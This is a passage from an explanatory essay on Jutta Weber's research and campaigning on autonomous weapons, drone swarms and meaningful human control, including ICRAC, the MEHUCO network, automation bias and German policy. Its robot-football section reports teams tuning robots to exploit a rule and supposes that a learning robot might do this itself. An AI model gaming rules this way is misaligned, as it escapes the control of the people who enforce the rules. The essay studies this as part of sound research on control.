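Much confusion comes from using the word "autonomous" in two senses. A general who hears that a drone is autonomous may imagine that it can judge a situation as a soldier would, when the engineer means something closer to an advanced torpedo. Weber accepts that complex software can have effects nobody predicted, but she denies that the machine intends them.

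Suchman and Weber conclude that agency, the capacity to act and make a difference, lies in arrangements of people and machines. When a remotely piloted drone kills someone, the pilot acts on what a camera shows and on what analysts, databases and lawyers have said about the target. An autonomous weapon system has no pilot, but people have still written its software, chosen its targets' characteristics and deployed it. It is therefore more useful to ask what each part of the arrangement allows the people in it to notice, question or stop, since it makes little sense to ask whether the human or the machine decided.

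Responsibility therefore extends well beyond the person who presses the button, because designers, suppliers and commanders also shape the outcome. The danger is that if hundreds of people share responsibility for a death, a court may find nobody guilty.

In *Kriegsmatrix*, Weber suspects that armies like autonomous weapons partly because they can pass responsibility to the machine. She insists that under the Geneva Conventions a human must be answerable for every military act. But a soldier cannot check the data a system was trained on or what it learns afterwards. She gives the example of the German company Helsing, which updates the software on its drones in Ukraine every week.

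Her two positions are compatible if agency describes how a death came about and responsibility is what the law assigns afterwards. The chapter with Suchman helps identify the people who might be responsible, but it is less helpful for dividing the blame among them.

### Skynet and Slaughterbots

Confusion about autonomy also affects how the public imagines these weapons. From 2020 Weber published several pieces on drone swarms, which are groups of drones that coordinate their movements, and on two rival ways of imagining them. One is Skynet, which shares its name with the surveillance programme and is the computer network in the *Terminator* films that becomes conscious and turns on humanity. The other is *Slaughterbots*, a short film that the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of AI, made with the computer scientist Stuart Russell in 2017. It had more than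 two million views within a few days.

*Slaughterbots* opens with a company boss presenting tiny drones with cameras, face recognition and explosives. He says 25 million dollars buys enough of them to kill half a city, "the bad half". Swarms then attack members of parliament and politically active students, whom their software has picked from social media profiles. Russell argues that a few people could launch any number of such drones, which would make them weapons of mass destruction.

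Weber thinks the Skynet picture makes AI look far too powerful and therefore easy to dismiss. People argue about whether machines will become conscious and overlook what existing software can do. Russell and his colleagues described senior defence officials who dismissed the risk because their experts did not expect "the Skynet thing" to happen. *Slaughterbots* seems more realistic to Weber. Its drones run ordinary programs that somebody has combined and given a list of victims, and they have no goals of their own. But in *Artificial intelligence and the socio-technical imaginary* (2021), she questions the idea that drones can be autonomous machines without human influence.

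Her approval of the film is in some tension with her other work, because the film's drones almost never miss. They kill exactly the people someone has chosen, a precision she has doubted since 2009. In her writing on Lavender, the danger is that the software picks the wrong people. An army could face both problems, but they call for different remedies, because better recognition software would reduce Lavender's errors and make a real slaughterbot more dangerous.

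Whether autonomous weapons already exist is also disputed, partly because definitions differ. Weber wrote in 2024 that autonomous drones were already in operation. She cited a Ukrainian company's 2023 announcement of their use and a United Nations report of an earlier, unconfirmed case in Libya. A year later she contributed a chapter on the carbon footprint and rare earth elements of future air combat systems to *Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). The volume's introduction describes fully autonomous weapons as largely "a conceptual possibility rather than an actual military reality". There, the term refers to weapons completely beyond human control, while Weber includes any weapon that can find and attack a target after someone has switched it on.

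## What has she done about autonomous weapons outside her own writing?

Weber wants governments to ban autonomous weapons and says she works for a ban through ICRAC. She has also led MEHUCO, a publicly funded research network on how people can keep control of such weapons. The network took its name, "Meaningful Human Control", from a central demand of campaigners, but by 2024 Weber doubted that armies could meet it at all.

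### ICRAC and the campaign against killer robots

The computer scientist Noel Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann, and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow founded ICRAC in 2009. It later co-founded Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons. ICRAC's members speak at United Nations meetings and send written proposals to the Secretary-General.

ICRAC asks governments to regulate robot weapons and to guarantee meaningful human control, which means that people keep real, not just formal, control over a weapon's use of force. An officer with two seconds to approve a target picked by a computer is formally in control, but can do little except trust the computer.

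Some members have tried to define real control more precisely. ICRAC's working papers include Sharkey's 2018 guidelines and a 2019 paper by Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini on what makes control "meaningful". Tamburrini had led ETHICBOTS, the robot ethics project Weber worked on.

The public record doesn't show when Weber joined ICRAC or what she has done there. Her profile on its website lists her expertise as media studies, technoscience, feminist studies, and surveillance, the military and security. The profile also links to a statement on technical questions from a UN meeting in May 2025, but Asaro delivered it, and nothing indicates that Weber helped write it.

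She was a member by 2021 at the latest, because she mentions her work for a ban in an undated Paderborn University interview, *Technikforscherin Prof. Dr. Jutta Weber über die Gefahren von Kampfdrohnen*. It dates from the pandemic, when Annegret Kramp-Karrenbauer was defence minister and wanted drones that the Bundeswehr (the German armed forces) could arm. Supporters said such drones would protect soldiers. Weber replied that neither Kramp-Karrenbauer nor her two predecessors had convincingly explained why the Bundeswehr needed them.

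She argued that drones make it easier for politicians to go to war, and recalled that President Obama had claimed he could intervene in Libya without congressional approval because he was sending no ground troops. She found it shameful that many politicians thought mainly of their own soldiers. People in parts of Pakistan, Afghanistan and Yemen lived in constant fear of the drones they heard overhead, and she cited studies of areas in Pakistan where parents often kept their children home from school.

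Weber also said that drones cannot ward off attacks because they are attack weapons, whose pilots usually follow a target for weeks or months. This is too strong, because a drone watching over a patrol can strike people who are about to ambush the patrol.

To show what a ban should prevent, she cited an attack on Saudi oil facilities in September 2019. The attackers, presumably Houthi rebels from Yemen, overwhelmed the air defences with 18 armed drones and seven cruise missiles. She asked readers to imagine partly or fully autonomous swarms being used worldwide. The attack also helps explain why a country might want automatic defences, since people would struggle to aim at 25 incoming weapons one by one.

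### Four years of MEHUCO

Weber led the MEHUCO network from Paderborn, with partners at the universities of Bonn, Hamburg and Hannover and at Ostfalia, where she had once taught robotics. The German research ministry gave the network about 2.25 million euros. According to Paderborn University's *Meaningful Human Control*, it ran from April 2022 to March 2026.

The network asked where the competing ideas of autonomy, control and responsibility come from, and how people and machines act together when an army uses such weapons. In *Under control?*, Paderborn University's announcement of the project, Weber criticises the constant attempts in the debate to assign the capacity to act either to humans or to machines. She took the same view in her chapter with Suchman. She adds that the new German government supported a ban, but that its definition of autonomous weapons deserved a close look.

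Paderborn's own project was about drone swarms. The Bonn team studied the interfaces through which people operate weapons, and Ostfalia experimented with robots that play football. Weber also wanted to reach people outside universities, and the plans included a documentary film and "walkshops" with politicians who work on security.

The network paid for fellowships for researchers from the global South, whose views Weber thought the Western debate neglected. Four of them, from Brazil, India, Nigeria and Zimbabwe, spent several days working with the network in Paderborn in May 2024. One of the four, Ishmael Bhila, stayed to complete a doctorate with Weber. Also in May 2024, Weber and her colleague Jens Hälterlein held an international conference, "Imaginations of Autonomy", on people, AI-based weapons and responsibility.

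A second conference, "Investigating the Kill Cloud", took place in Berlin from 29 November to 1 December 2024. The "kill cloud" is the network of drones, data links, databases and analysts behind a modern air strike. Whistleblowers, artists and researchers took part.

Paderborn University's *Meaningful Human Control* (2024) names Weber as the organiser, in cooperation with the Disruption Network Lab, which holds conferences on technology and politics. The Lab's *Investigating the Kill Cloud* (2024) names the Lab's director, Tatiana Bazzichelli, as curator and Weber as her collaborator, so the two probably shared the work. On the last day, both attended a round table where participants could plan further research, publications and advocacy, according to Re-Imagine Europe's *Unfolding the Kill Cloud Round Table* (2024).

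Weber evidently doesn't separate research from campaigning. She had publicly called for a ban before MEHUCO began, so a supporter of autonomous weapons could reasonably suspect that the project's conclusions were fixed in advance. The partners' work offers some reassurance, because not all of them approached the subject as she did.

According to Re-Imagine Europe, Weber has led a second network, Ubitag, on "being tagged" and the digital reorganisation of the world, with funding from the same ministry.

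MEHUCO seems not to have published a joint report on its findings, which are spread across its members' own publications. The University of Bonn lists its team's work. Thomas Christian Bächle and Jascha Bareis edited *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, to which Weber contributed a chapter. Christoph Ernst wrote about Iran Air Flight 655, which an American warship shot down in 1988. The case is relevant because people controlled the ship's weapons. They misread the information on their screens and mistook a climbing airliner for an attacking fighter.

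### Why an operator may not be in control

Weber and Hälterlein set out their doubts about meaningful human control in a 2024 article. Their example is the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a planned network of fighter jets, drones and shared data that Germany, France, Spain and Belgium were developing for use from about 2040. An expert group founded by Airbus and a German research institute believes that informed and accountable people can stay in charge of FCAS.

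A demonstration program shows how this might work. Its screen displays an aerial picture in which software has marked two vehicles as targets. The software gives an 83 per cent probability that one is a Russian SA-22, an air defence vehicle, and frames the parts it has classified as a cannon and a radar. Green ticks appear next to the rules of engagement and signals intelligence. The operator can click buttons to investigate further before confirming the target.

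Hälterlein and Weber object that such checks take time, when the purpose of the system is to save time. Checking 40 targets for half a minute each takes 20 minutes, and an operator who skips the checks has to trust the software.

The extra information may not help much either. A frame around the radar shows the operator which detail mattered, but not why the software classified it as a radar, or why a radar and a cannon together indicate an SA-22 rather than another vehicle. Image recognition often relies on neural networks, whose workings even experts cannot follow in detail.

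Part of the decision comes before the operator has seen anything, because someone also has to decide how probable a target must be before the software marks it. A lower threshold makes the software miss fewer real targets but mark more vehicles that are not targets. An operator who concentrates on the marked vehicles may overlook the targets the software misses.

People also tend to trust automatic advice, which psychologists call automation bias. Hälterlein and Weber cite research which found that the bias affected teams as well as individuals, and that training and explicit instructions to check the advice did not prevent it. According to another study they cite, the bias contributed to US Patriot missiles shooting down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq War. They suspect that a figure like 83 per cent makes the bias worse because it looks objective.

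They conclude that armies cannot have meaningful control unless they give up the speed they want from automation, and that even then such control does not seem feasible. They regard military promises of "responsible AI" as a way of evading criticism. They also think it is wrong to blame a mistake entirely on the operator.

The conflict between speed and checking doesn't prove that control is impossible. Software that searches a large area and marks two vehicles saves a lot of time, even if a person then spends ten minutes on each. The operator also doesn't need to know how a neural network works. Doctors use laboratory tests they couldn't explain in detail, because they know roughly how often the results are wrong. An army would need to know the software's error rates in the conditions where it is fighting. These are hard to obtain, because an enemy will disguise its vehicles and change its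 tactics.

Hälterlein and Weber are more convincing when the targets are people, since a civilian is much harder to recognise than an air defence vehicle. They doubt that a result could be trustworthy in such cases without a deeper understanding of the situation.

Their example also shows a gap in the campaign for a ban. The demonstration program leaves the decision to a person, so a ban on weapons that attack without a human decision would not affect it. In 2024, her third year as head of a network named after meaningful human control, Weber published an article on algorithmic warfare. In its summary, she complains that people had long neglected military data analysis in favour of autonomous weapons and meaningful human control.

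### Can engineers build control in?

Two of her partners at Ostfalia, Daniel Giffhorn and Reinhard Gerndt, treat control as an engineering question and study it by experiment. In *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Systems* (2024), they use football matches between humanoid robots as a substitute for armed conflict. The robots play without outside control, and human referees enforce the rules through a device called the game controller. One part of each robot's software is designed to win, and another restricts the robot to legal moves.

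Control can weaken even in this setting. Two robots fighting for the ball must separate within 15 seconds. The one that started counting first withdraws first, which may give the other a chance to score. Teams adjusted their robots' timing because they preferred a possible penalty to a certain chance for the opponent. A robot that learns might adjust its timing by itself, and Giffhorn and Gerndt ask whether the programmer, the operator or the robot would then be responsible. They also report that penalising the wrong robot is a typical mistake among people operating the game controller in hectic moments.

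Giffhorn and Gerndt break the problem into smaller ones, such as how an automatic referee could train robots to obey the rules, but they don't claim to have solved it. Unlike football, war has no neutral referee who can stop it, and many fighters look like civilians, while football players are easy to tell apart. A method that worked in football might therefore fail in battle, though one that failed in football would be a poor choice for a weapon.

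The Bonn team's position on meaningful control is less clear. It set out to identify criteria for such control and explore how engineers could implement them, according to the University of Bonn's *Research Project*. Yet the University of Bonn's *Scenarios of Interaction* warns that the phrase has "a calming effect in public debates" and that it is often unclear which criteria make control meaningful. The legal scholar Christian Marxsen also wants a more precise definition. Marxsen (2026), in *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg* ("The Limits of Automation in War"), urges Germany to work hard for international regulation.

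*Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a report by researchers at the Bundestag, the German parliament, sets out five criteria for human control of lethal autonomous weapons. They cover understanding of the system, predictability, monitoring, effective ways to intervene, and responsibility for the outcome. The report treats swarms and weapons that have lost their data connection as special cases.

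Weber and Hälterlein would probably answer that a learning system cannot meet the first two criteria. Even if they are right, the list is useful, because a government that applied it strictly would have to reject the systems they criticise. People who disagree about whether control is possible could then agree about a particular weapon.

### A call for clear limits

In August 2026, Weber gave an interview to epd, a Protestant news agency in Germany. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *KI-Expertin* reports that she called ethical warfare with autonomous weapons hardly possible and asked for clear limits on their use. She warned that algorithms represent a complex reality inadequately yet decide about people's lives. Her call for "clear limits" doesn't show that she has dropped her earlier demand for a ban, since a ban would be one such limit.

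A month later, Eckert reported in *Autonome Waffen* (2026) that the Bundeswehr's new AI policy no longer equates human control with human interaction, and that the defence ministry would let weapons act on their own in some circumstances. On 21 November, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons but did not decide whether they would be binding (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026).

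The German policy shows that Weber was right in 2022 to ask how the government defined its terms. The ministry gave Eckert the example of a ship whose defences, once a person has released them, fight incoming missiles, drones and attack boats by themselves. Supporters of a ban may accept part of this. Giffhorn and Gerndt note that Altmann, one of ICRAC's founders, would exempt close-range defence systems. The ministry's other example was suppressive fire against enemy positions to rescue soldiers who have been cut off. That is much harder to defend, because people are in those positions and a machine may not recognise that some are trying to surrender.
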